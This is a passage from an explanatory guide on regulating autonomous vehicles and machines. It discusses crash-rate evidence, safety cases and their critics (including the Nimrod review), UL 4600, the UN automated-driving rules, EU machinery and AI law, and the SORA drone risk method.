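Jang compares types of crash, which requires no mileage data and so can include every operator. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, human drivers hit the car in front as often as another car hits them from behind. Driverless cars hit the car in front about 0.12 times for each time another car hit them from behind. Without the dominant operator, the ratio was 0.14, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.45. This suggests that other companies' cars also hit the vehicle ahead much less often than they are hit from behind. The ratio doesn't show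 how often they crash, since a company with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same ratio.

Crash rates can differ enormously between systems. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It isn't a commercial robotaxi service, but the result shows why a regulator shouldn't assume that a new system performs like Waymo's.

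### Near misses as early evidence

Serious crashes are too rare to judge a new version quickly, so researchers look for more frequent events that might predict them. One common measure is time to collision, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they approach each other. If it drops below a chosen limit, such as 1.5 seconds, the encounter counts as a near miss.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how researchers estimate crash rates from near misses using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes. They fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to the point of collision. Suppose that in a million miles, 1,000 encounters come within 1.5 seconds of a collision, 100 within 1 second and 10 within half a second. The number falls tenfold with each half-second, so the curve predicts one collision per million miles.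 Researchers have applied the theory to data from automated vehicles' sensors in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

Estimating the rate of collisions from near misses works only if collisions are an extreme form of the same events. That is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but not for one that usually keeps a generous distance and occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at all, because it may hit someone without having a series of closer and closer calls first. If the data come from the car's own sensors, they may also leave out near misses with people it didn't detect.

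Some apparent near misses are safe. Goodall describes an American study in which drivers approached a queue at speed and then moved into an empty turning lane. The sensor data looked like a near crash, so the researchers had to check video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm, which they couldn't do with a driverless car.

Developers have also counted disengagements, the times when a human test driver takes over from the software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn against treating a falling rate as proof of safety, because test drivers may miss more problems as the software improves. A company can also lower the rate by telling its drivers to intervene less.

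To validate a near-miss measure, researchers would have to define it in advance, use it to predict crash rates for different cities and software versions, and compare the predictions with later crashes. The type of crash they predict would have to be common enough to test the measure. Waymo's cars had about 80 crashes with an airbag deployment by June 2026, and chance typically changes a count of that size by no more than about 22% either way, so a prediction of 160 would clearly have been wrong. With only 3 serious crashes, chance could explain the difference from a prediction of either 1 or 8.

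The measure also has to keep working after developers start using it as a target. A car could learn to avoid near misses ahead by braking sharply, which might cause more drivers to hit it from behind. Until a measure has passed such tests, a rise in near misses is a good reason for an official to investigate a new version, but a fall is not enough reason to relax its permit.

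## Writing the safety case and testing its argument

The pallet truck's developer now has a scope, an acceptance criterion, a list of hazards, test results and some estimated failure rates. A regulator who receives these as separate files still has to work out whether together they show that the truck is safe enough to use. The developer gives its own answer in a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

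### From codes to arguments

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links their development to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Before safety cases were adopted, European developers mostly had to comply with detailed safety codes. Afterwards, they had to argue for themselves that their systems were acceptably safe (Kelly, 2003).

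The structure comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s separated a claim from the data behind it and from the "warrant", the reason the data support the claim. Researchers at the University of York first tried to use Toulmin's scheme directly. But engineers needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail, according to *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study from REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. York therefore developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws an argument as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

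### A small case for the truck

Suppose the owner has accepted a top speed of 1.2 m/s, and the truck now brakes for anything its scanner detects in its path within 2.5 m, whatever the camera labels it. The developer makes this top claim: "In the mapped aisles of this hall, the truck will strike no more than one person in 50 years on average, and no further reasonably practicable measure would reduce that risk." Five smaller claims support it (the numbers are invented):

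| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The hazard list covers the likely ways of striking someone | Lists from two independent teams, and past incidents | Two teams and the incident records would seldom all miss a common hazard | The teams had different blind spots |
| B. Someone is in the truck's path without noticing it about 20 times a year | A year of video of the old, manually driven truck | The hall and the work are the same | Pickers take no more chances with the new truck |
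| C. The truck fails to stop in at most one in 1,000 of those encounters | 3,000 staged approaches to dummies, with no failures | By the rule of three, a worse truck would probably have failed at least once | The approaches are independent and realistic |
| D. The truck keeps to its aisles and its speed limit | Tests of the map check and both wheel sensors | The truck stops if either check fails | Staff update the map when they move a rack |
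| E. No further measure is reasonably practicable | Rejected options, with their costs | Each would cost far more than its benefit justifies | The list includes the best options |

Claims B and C together give the number in the top claim, because 20 encounters a year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failure, make 0.02 strikes a year, or one every 50 years. Claim E is separate because meeting a numerical target does not show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, lists the assumption that it does among common problems. A complete case would also cover falling loads and blocked fire exits.

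Hawkins recommends separating claims about the machine from reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the test engineers' qualifications. Otherwise readers can lose track of the main argument.

### Three doubts about the truck

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of the argument a "defeater". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for a claim.

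**The floor might be wet.** At 1.2 m/s the truck needs about 2 m to stop on a wet floor and has 2.5 m, so claim C still holds. An official could still ask for a test with the most slippery liquid in the warehouse, which might be cooking oil.

**The 3,000 approaches might be too alike.** Suppose the testers used 30 arrangements of dummies and shelves and repeated each one 100 times. With a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, the tests provide about as much evidence as 59 independent approaches. That is only enough to support a failure rate below roughly one in 20, which would allow one strike a year. Claim C may still be true, but the developer hasn't shown it. More repeats would hardly help, so the developer needs more arrangements or a separate argument based on checking the simple braking software.

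**A picker might be lying on the floor**, where the scanner's beam would pass over them. If this happened in the truck's path once in ten years, these accidents alone would be five times the limit. Claim C is false for people on the floor, and the tests didn't reveal this because every dummy was standing or crouching. The developer has to add a lower scanner and repeat the tests. If that scanner costs only £2,000, claim E was probably false too.

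Hawkins lists five ways to respond to a doubt: refute it, change the system or the argument, give better reasons for confidence, add an operating procedure, or monitor for the problem after release. In his worked example, an insulin pump, one response is too weak. The developers learn from earlier pumps that the materials can cause allergic reactions, a hazard missing from their list. They add it, then defend the list as complete because qualified people followed a rigorous process, even though that process had just missed a known hazard. The example also includes a better response, a procedure for users to report new hazards.

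### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a safety case. UL's *Intent and key principles* says the standard prescribes the topics developers must cover. These include foreseeable misuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*. Each topic has prompts about what to consider. The prompts in the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), mainly concern light road vehicles, although many also suit other machines. The third edition, from March 2023, added driverless lorries. The pallet truck's developer would still have to add its own prompts about forks and racks.

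The scope statement on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, calls the requirements necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. An official therefore can't treat conformity as proof that a product is safe.

UL 4600 also requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial 2021 guide by one of the standard's main contributors, explains this role. The assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and that readers can trace each claim to its evidence, while experts from the development team assess the technical content. The developer doesn't have to show the case to outsiders, and the assessment report doesn't reproduce it. A regulator who wants to read the argument needs some other power to obtain it.

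### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe and ignited. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

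BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. In his summary of the review, Haddon-Cave says that BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately didn't tell the ministry how many. The fire hazard from the hot pipe was among them, and the ministry's team later rated it "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

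In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. He calls military safety cases of the time "self-fulfilling prophesies" because the people writing them set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

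In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (first published in 2011), Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, makes a similar objection to safety cases in general. In Hawkins's summary, she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe look for favourable evidence and tend to ignore the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. They also often start the safety case after the design is finished, too late for the argument to change it, and treat the task as paperwork.

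Leveson's critics and supporters can both cite the Nimrod accident report. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says that the report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He advised the ministry to keep them, shorten them, write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases". In December 2009 he said that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations.

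The Nimrod safety case is strong evidence that such documents can give false reassurance. It is weaker evidence against the whole method, because a manufacturer that hides unfinished work and an adviser that doesn't read the manufacturer's work could defeat almost any approval process.

### Can developers argue against themselves?

Some engineers doubt that safety cases cause more bias than other methods. In a mailing-list discussion of Leveson's views, Peter Ladkin (2014), a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the people who approve civil aircraft don't suffer from it too. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another thread on the list, knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias. These personal observations suggest that a developer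 who wants approval has much the same incentive under either system, but not that either system controls that incentive well.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias. Supporters of safety cases mostly accept the problem and try to limit it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes writing a safety case as "motivated reasoning" and recommends a systematic search for defeaters.

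*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes recording doubts and the responses to them as routinely as engineers record hazards. It also suggests writing a counter-case, a full argument that the top claim is false. The truck's counter-case might begin with "The truck will strike someone within a year". Its author would then have a reason to look for fallen pickers and repetitive tests.

A developer can also fill the record with easy doubts, or superficial "defeaters". *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that these can inflate confidence, and recommends recording how serious each doubt is and the reason for dismissing it. Published examples are scarce. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched papers from 2004 to 2024 and ended up with six safety arguments that included defeaters, some of them from the research team's own work on drones.

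Independent reviewers have less reason to want the system approved, and may know of problems elsewhere. But *Assurance 2.0* points out that they usually arrive late, when changes are expensive. The Nimrod safety case also shows why reviewers need to check both completeness and substance. A simple completeness check would have found the open hazards, but only someone who understood the aircraft could have seen that "tolerable" was the wrong rating for a catastrophic fire.

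### Do safety cases work?

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases "weak". They work at York, where much of the method originated, so they have no obvious reason to understate its benefits. The main study they found relies on published papers and interviews in which practitioners assessed their own methods. They describe reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

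Better evidence would be hard to collect. Companies won't pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without, and serious accidents are too rare for a comparison of a few projects to show a difference. Habli and colleagues outline a study of aircraft software that would compare safety cases with hazard logs and with the standard certification documents. The study would first measure whether engineers understood the hazards better, then count safety events caused by software over five years. They also argue that safety cases should realistically be judged against the alternatives, such as detailed standards for each industry, because those have seldom been rigorously tested either.

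Habli and colleagues report no experiments on whether reviewers catch planted errors, but a regulator could run one cheaply. Suppose an official adds ten errors to a copy of the truck's safety case, and the reviewers find seven of them along with 14 genuine errors. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the safety case has about 20 genuine errors, and the reviewers missed about six. But ten planted errors is a small sample, so the reviewers' true success rate could be from 35% to 93%, and they could have missed between one and 26 genuine errors. The official would learn more by repeating the test on several safety cases, with errors like those that have caused accidents.

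### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers want to calculate how confident a reader should be in the top claim. They assign a probability to each smaller claim and combine the probabilities, often with a Bayesian network.

Confidence in the whole argument depends on how the doubts about its claims are related. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five claims in the truck's safety case. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five claims are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. That chance could be as high as 95% if the same mistake would make all five false, or as low as 75% if no two would ever be false together. The relationship has a larger effect when two lines of evidence support the same claim. If each has a 10% chance of being misleading, both mislead 1% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% of the time if both rely on the same scanner.

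The inputs are also usually guesses. A white paper by BlackBerry QNX, a software company, warns that estimates such as "about 60%" can produce an overall confidence figure with 11 decimal places. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of the techniques usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a comparison with past systems.

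BlackBerry QNX also points out that without numbers it is harder to see which inputs matter most. The truck's developer can use the estimated risk to see this, without an overall confidence figure. If pickers step in front of the truck twice as often as estimated from the video, the average time between strikes falls from 50 years to 25. If the staged approaches were as repetitive as the second doubt suggests, the tests can support a figure of only one year. A regulator can use this comparison to decide what to check first, but a rule such as "approve at 90% confidence" would encourage developers to adjust their guesses until they reached 90%.

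### A reviewer's procedure

An official could review a safety case in this order:

1. **Compare the top claim with the permit application.** The place, speed, people, software version and period of use should match. If the owner wants to run ten trucks, a claim about one truck isn't enough.
2. **Start with the claim that has the most serious consequences and the least backup.** For the truck this is claim C, since nothing else protects a picker who hasn't noticed it. Follow it down to the evidence before reading the rest.
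3. **Ask for the raw evidence.** This means the log of every test run, including aborted and excluded ones, the original video and the dated list of open hazards. Choose some runs at random and recalculate the result. If the developer ran 3,200 approaches and reported 3,000, find out what happened in the other 200.
4. **Visit the site.** Ask pickers, cleaners and maintenance staff whether the description matches what happens. In evidence to an earlier British rail inquiry, which Haddon-Cave quotes, a former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground.
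5. **Read the dismissed doubts, then write a short counter-case.** Check who dismissed each serious doubt and on what evidence. Ask someone who didn't work on the truck to spend a day arguing that it is unsafe.
6. **Record what each remaining doubt means for the decision.** The fallen picker is a reason to refuse a permit until the truck has a lower scanner. The repetitive tests might justify a trial with no pickers in the aisles while the developer collects better evidence.

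The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide describes several signs of a weak safety case that an official can recognise without specialist knowledge. An early assumption may reappear as a fact a hundred pages later. Every expert judgement may favour the developer, or the developer may defer serious problems to an action plan with no firm dates. Developers sometimes use the same safety margin twice. The truck has 0.5 m to spare on a wet floor, for example, and a developer who uses that margin to excuse worn brakes can't also use it to cover a slow scanner.

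Under the guide, developers should also state their system's weaknesses openly, for example in the summary. If the truck's summary mentions none, the official can ask the developer to name the three most likely ways the truck could still hurt someone, and then check whether the safety case covers them.

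## What approval regimes ask for and who checks it

An official can follow that procedure only if the law gives them access to the safety case, and often it doesn't. A manufacturer can sell most machines in Europe before any authority has read the risk assessment. In the United States, no federal official has to approve a driverless car's software before the car carries passengers.

The main regimes differ in what the developer must produce, who checks it first and what the authority can do about it:

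| Regime | What the developer produces | Who checks it before use | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185, for road vehicles | Safety management system, test evidence and safety case | National approval authority, or a test organisation it appoints | Demand more tests, refuse or withdraw approval |
| US federal law, for road vehicles | Its own certificate that the vehicle meets existing standards | Nobody at federal level | Investigate and order a recall |
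| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Evidence that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Approval agency and transport ministers | Refuse, restrict, suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment and technical file | Usually the manufacturer, but an outside body for some learned safety functions | Order a correction, restriction or recall |
| SORA, for drones | Scored assessment of a planned operation | National aviation authority | Refuse, or permit within stated limits |

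### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving at level 3 and above. Their technical content is much the same, but they belong to different treaties (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea that use type approval, in which an authority approves each model before the manufacturer can sell it. They recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether to put it into domestic law.

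The two also take effect differently. Regulation No. 185 takes effect on 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the regulation on 30 July, and they have six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that entry into force was expected in about a month, which doesn't match that schedule. The template needed only the vote to take effect, according to the procedure in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but it places no duty on manufacturers until a country adopts it.

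Under both sets of rules, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning its own procedures for finding, reducing and tracking risk, and auditors have to examine it. The manufacturer must show that its simulators and other test methods give credible results. It also writes a safety case, arguing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. The authority can then test that argument for itself. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft template, says authorities may require demonstrations, audits or additional tests. (Manufacturers also have to monitor and report on their vehicles after approval.)

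The rules set few fixed pass/fail criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and later monitoring than on strict test methods. The draft template did require that an automated vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision". No manufacturer can guarantee that, so officials still have to judge whether the safety case shows a tolerable risk.

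Much of that judgement concerns how well the tests cover the operating domain. Regulation No. 185, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, requires the manufacturer to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide that coverage was reasonable. Assessors then check whether its simulation, track and road tests together support the safety case. Since road tests are part of that evidence, Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence.

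The manufacturer chooses the coverage metric, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose ten conditions, such as rain, darkness and roadworks, can each be present or absent, and the manufacturer runs two tests, one with all ten present and one with none. Those tests cover all 20 individual settings, so the manufacturer can report 100% coverage. But they cover only half of the 180 possible pairs of settings, and 0.2% of the 1,024 full combinations. Officials reading a coverage figure therefore need to know what the manufacturer counted.

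The authority's own tests are better at exposing unreliable evidence than at finding rare failures. If the authority repeats 20 of the developer's tests, chosen at random, and 10% of the reported results are wrong, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one wrong result. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 18%.

Under the EU's existing rules on automated driving, approval authorities or the test organisations they appoint, called "technical services", carry out the assessments, according to EUR-Lex. The European Commission (2025) has published a guide to those rules and two additions to the guide, partly so that authorities across the EU work in the same way.

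Consistency matters because other countries accept an approval without repeating the review. When Switzerland asked whether the UN regulation's requirements for authorities also applied to those that accept another country's approval, Britain replied that they applied only to the authority granting it. An official in a receiving country therefore relies on the competence of an authority that the manufacturer may have chosen.

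The UN forum has not settled whether one authority may approve a vehicle based on another authority's audit of the manufacturer. Papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include an objection from three industry groups to a proposal that the same authority should do both. The groups say this would lead to double or triple approvals of the same management system. Their concern about cost is reasonable, but an authority that relies on another's certificate should at least see what the auditors found.

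British officials have also found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. A new drafting group is due to meet on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

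### American self-certification

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none yet covers automated driving. A car with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every standard even if its software drives badly. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a review of how 81 standards apply to unusual vehicle designs. That work helps manufacturers show that such vehicles comply, but it doesn't add a standard for automated driving. States set their own conditions for operating driverless cars.

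*Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains the main difference between type approval and self-certification. Under type approval, the authority relies mostly on test records and approval files from before the vehicle goes on sale, while under self-certification it relies mostly on reports of what happens afterwards. NHTSA is seeking to renew its incident-reporting requirement for three years, in a version that demands less of companies.

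The difference matters most for problems that a test could have revealed. An approval authority could have asked Waymo to demonstrate its cars at a closed freeway ramp before allowing them on freeways. An approval test is unlikely to reveal a flaw that appears once in 10 million miles, so both systems depend on reports from the road to find such flaws.

The United States helped write the UN template, but Sidley thinks it "almost certainly" won't adopt the text. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and whether a safety case is convincing is a matter of judgement. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with safety cases among the proposed topics, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace the state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework.

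Some other countries have gone beyond voluntary guidance. According to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026), Singapore approves a safety case for each operating domain, Dubai requires third-party certification, and Australia is designing a system around a mandatory safety case.

### British authorisation

In Britain, a vehicle will need technical approval and then authorisation as self-driving. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to play a central part in technical approval. The Automated Vehicles Act governs authorisation, and ministers will apply the "careful and competent" standard when deciding whether to grant it. A company has to take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and an operator needs a licence to run vehicles with nobody in charge of them.

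Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, and can change, suspend or withdraw it. The Act also makes it an offence for the responsible company to give false safety information or withhold information relevant to safety. This gives officials some protection against a misleading safety case, although they still have to discover that something is missing. In July 2026, Gardner wrote that much of the secondary legislation was still to come, including rules on authorisation and licensing. Until ministers complete it, a developer can't know exactly what an application has to contain.

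### Machines that change their own behaviour

The pallet truck falls under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must assess the risks of software updates it foresees when it sells the machine. According to the regulation's introduction, the assessment must also cover risks from "an intended evolution of its behaviour to operate with varying levels of autonomy". If the truck is meant to learn faster routes from experience, the manufacturer must consider before selling it whether those routes could take it past a busy doorway.

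Manufacturers assess most machines themselves and show their technical file to an authority on request, although *Embodied AI* (2025) gives the impression that outside bodies test every machine. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must take part in assessing some products, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring ..." (the wording of the regulation's first annex) and such systems when the manufacturer builds them into a machine.

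The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so people disagree about whether the term covers a frozen neural network, meaning one whose weights do not change after training. Most developers freeze a network before they release it, so the answer affects most of them.

On the narrow reading, a frozen network has stopped evolving, so its manufacturer may not need a notified body. This reading is the more natural one. The regulation's introduction supports it by describing machines that "can learn to perform new actions", which a frozen network can't do. The drafting history supports it too, since the European Commission's 2021 proposal referred to AI systems in general and lawmakers replaced this with the phrase about self-evolving behaviour.

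The argument for the broad reading is that a network's behaviour evolved during training, and freezing the weights doesn't make them easier to check. The word "partially" could also cover a network that the manufacturer retrains and replaces every few months.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, but under it a manufacturer could approve its own frozen network for detecting people, even though the main reasons for wanting an outside check still apply. Until a court or official guidance settles the matter, a cautious manufacturer can involve a notified body anyway, or keep the learned component out of the safety function. The truck in the safety case brakes without using the camera's labels, so its manufacturer has a good argument that the camera doesn't perform the safety function.

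### What remains of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, would also have placed direct duties on manufacturers of such machines, but Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of that overlap. It moved machinery from Section A of the Act's first annex, where the duties on high-risk AI apply directly, to Section B, where they apply through each product's own law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Commission must add the relevant requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028 through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation.

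That could leave a gap of about 18 months after the machinery rules start to apply. The general safety requirements apply throughout, but EUROGIP says there are no harmonised machinery standards on AI yet. Once the AI Act's standards are available, manufacturers may use those in the meantime. A notified body that assesses a learned safety function in February 2027 may therefore have to decide for itself how much testing is enough.

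The AI Act's duties still apply directly to other high-risk systems. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes the main duty as a documented risk-management system covering the product's whole life. The developer has to identify risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them and test the result. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act gives no figure for this.

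The Act also requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. A stop button and good training could satisfy much of this without any evidence that supervisors catch failures in time.

Regulation 2026/1744 also delayed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that remain in Section A, such as toys. For most of the listed uses, developers check their own systems.

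*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the Act's assessment procedures assume a system that an assessor can test at one point in time. A system that keeps learning may behave differently a month after the test. The developer can avoid a new assessment by describing planned changes in the first one, but the Commission hasn't said whether unpredictable drift within fixed limits counts as planned.

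### One drone flight through SORA

The specific operations risk assessment (SORA) is a method that regulators designed for their own use. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, wrote it for drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules but don't need a fully certified aircraft. The EU accepts it in applications for permission to fly. The operator works through a series of tables, and an official can repeat each step.

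Suppose a company wants an autonomous drone to inspect a power line beyond the pilot's sight. The drone is 2.5 m across and flies at up to 30 m/s. The line crosses farmland and hamlets with up to 200 people per square kilometre. Version 2.5 of the method gives these results:

| Step | This flight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to people on the ground | Up to 3 m across and 35 m/s, over fewer than 500 people per km² | Class 5 |
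| Measures that reduce ground risk | Tested parachute that cuts the danger by about 90% | Class 4 |
| Risk of meeting other aircraft | Low flight in uncontrolled airspace over countryside | Class b, on a scale from a to d |
| Overall assurance level | Ground class 4 with air class b | Level III, on a scale from I to VI |

The company also needs a basic way to avoid other aircraft and must show that the drone won't stray over a busier area nearby. It then works through 17 safety objectives, on matters such as maintenance and crew training. The assurance level determines how strong the evidence for each objective must be. The company's declaration is enough for the least demanding objectives. Others require test results or analysis, and an independent body must check the evidence for the strictest ones.

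The classes stand for rough probabilities. Level III corresponds to losing control of the drone about once in 1,000 flight hours. If a falling drone would hit anyone within 65 m² of ground, then at 200 people per km² it would hit 0.013 people on average (200 × 65 / 1,000,000). The parachute reduces this to 0.0013. If everyone hit dies, the expected toll is about 1.3 deaths per million flight hours, close to the method's target of one.

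An official can also see how a different route would change the requirements. Over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre, the ground risk is class 6, or class 5 with the parachute, and the assurance level rises to IV, which corresponds to losing control once in 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate directly would take 30,000 hours of flying without a loss of control, up from 3,000, so the company might prefer to fly around the suburb.

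The tables are coarse. A route over 499 people per square kilometre gets a lower class than one over 501, and a route with a low average density can still pass over a crowded fair. The method would also be hard to adapt to robotaxis. A drone's risk to people on the ground depends mainly on whether it falls and how many people are below it. A car has to respond correctly to each person it meets, so its size, its speed and the local population are much weaker predictors of its risk.

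### Fixed tests or a safety case?

Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight* reports that Consumer Reports, in comments to NHTSA on the UN template, said any comparison with a competent human driver needs "clear, objective and measurable safety criteria". AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, welcomed the draft's preference for performance over prescriptive requirements. These positions do not necessarily conflict, because a performance requirement can include a number. Nolte and colleagues describe concrete metrics and checklists as one way to make the law clearer, and precise definitions of safety and risk as another.

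Fixed tests suit an authority with few specialists. Every developer faces the same test, and a failure gives the authority a clear legal reason to refuse approval. But developers can design a product for the test. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A developer of a learned component could get a misleading result without cheating, by training it on published test scenarios.

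A safety case requires the developer to address hazards that no official thought to test. But two competent officials can read the same argument and disagree, and a refusal based on "insufficient coverage" is harder to defend in court than one based on a failed braking test. Skilled writing may also help a company do better than a competitor with a safer vehicle.

Regulators should use fixed tests for well-known dangers, such as school buses and construction zones, and a safety case for the rest. They should vary the details of each test and keep some scenarios secret. The UN rules allow this, but it depends on authorities using their power to test. American law is well suited to fixed tests, but nobody has yet written any for automated driving.

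### When the developer knows more than the official

A full safety case can be too large for an authority to check. If a case has 400 claims and tracing each to its evidence takes four hours, a single reviewer needs 1,600 hours, most of a working year. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, proposes giving the regulator summary reports because the full cases may be "impractical to scrutinise". That would save time, but the developer would decide what to leave out. An authority that accepts summaries should keep the right to inspect any part of the full case, and should use it on parts it selects itself.

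Authorities can also delegate checking. The risks of doing so became clear after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing allowed a flight-control function called MCAS to move part of the tail about four times as far as first planned. An international review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate.

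Even an expert official depends on the developer for data. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and in 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report. The car had recorded what happened, but officials needed someone to give them the recording and tell them what to look for.

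Newer designs may widen this gap. In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warns about "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Investigators may find it hard to reproduce such a system's mistake or trace its cause. British officials raise two problems with approving a driving system separately from the car, which would let a supplier sell it to several manufacturers without repeated assessments. The supplier might withhold information from the manufacturer, and it could be unclear which of them is legally responsible.

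Authorities can ease the shortage by sharing reviewers and findings. A new series of workshops under the UN forum began in October 2026 so that countries can compare how they apply the rules. An authority that uses outside reviewers should choose them itself, even if the developer pays them, because a reviewer who needs the developer's next contract has a reason to be lenient.

### What a regulator should require

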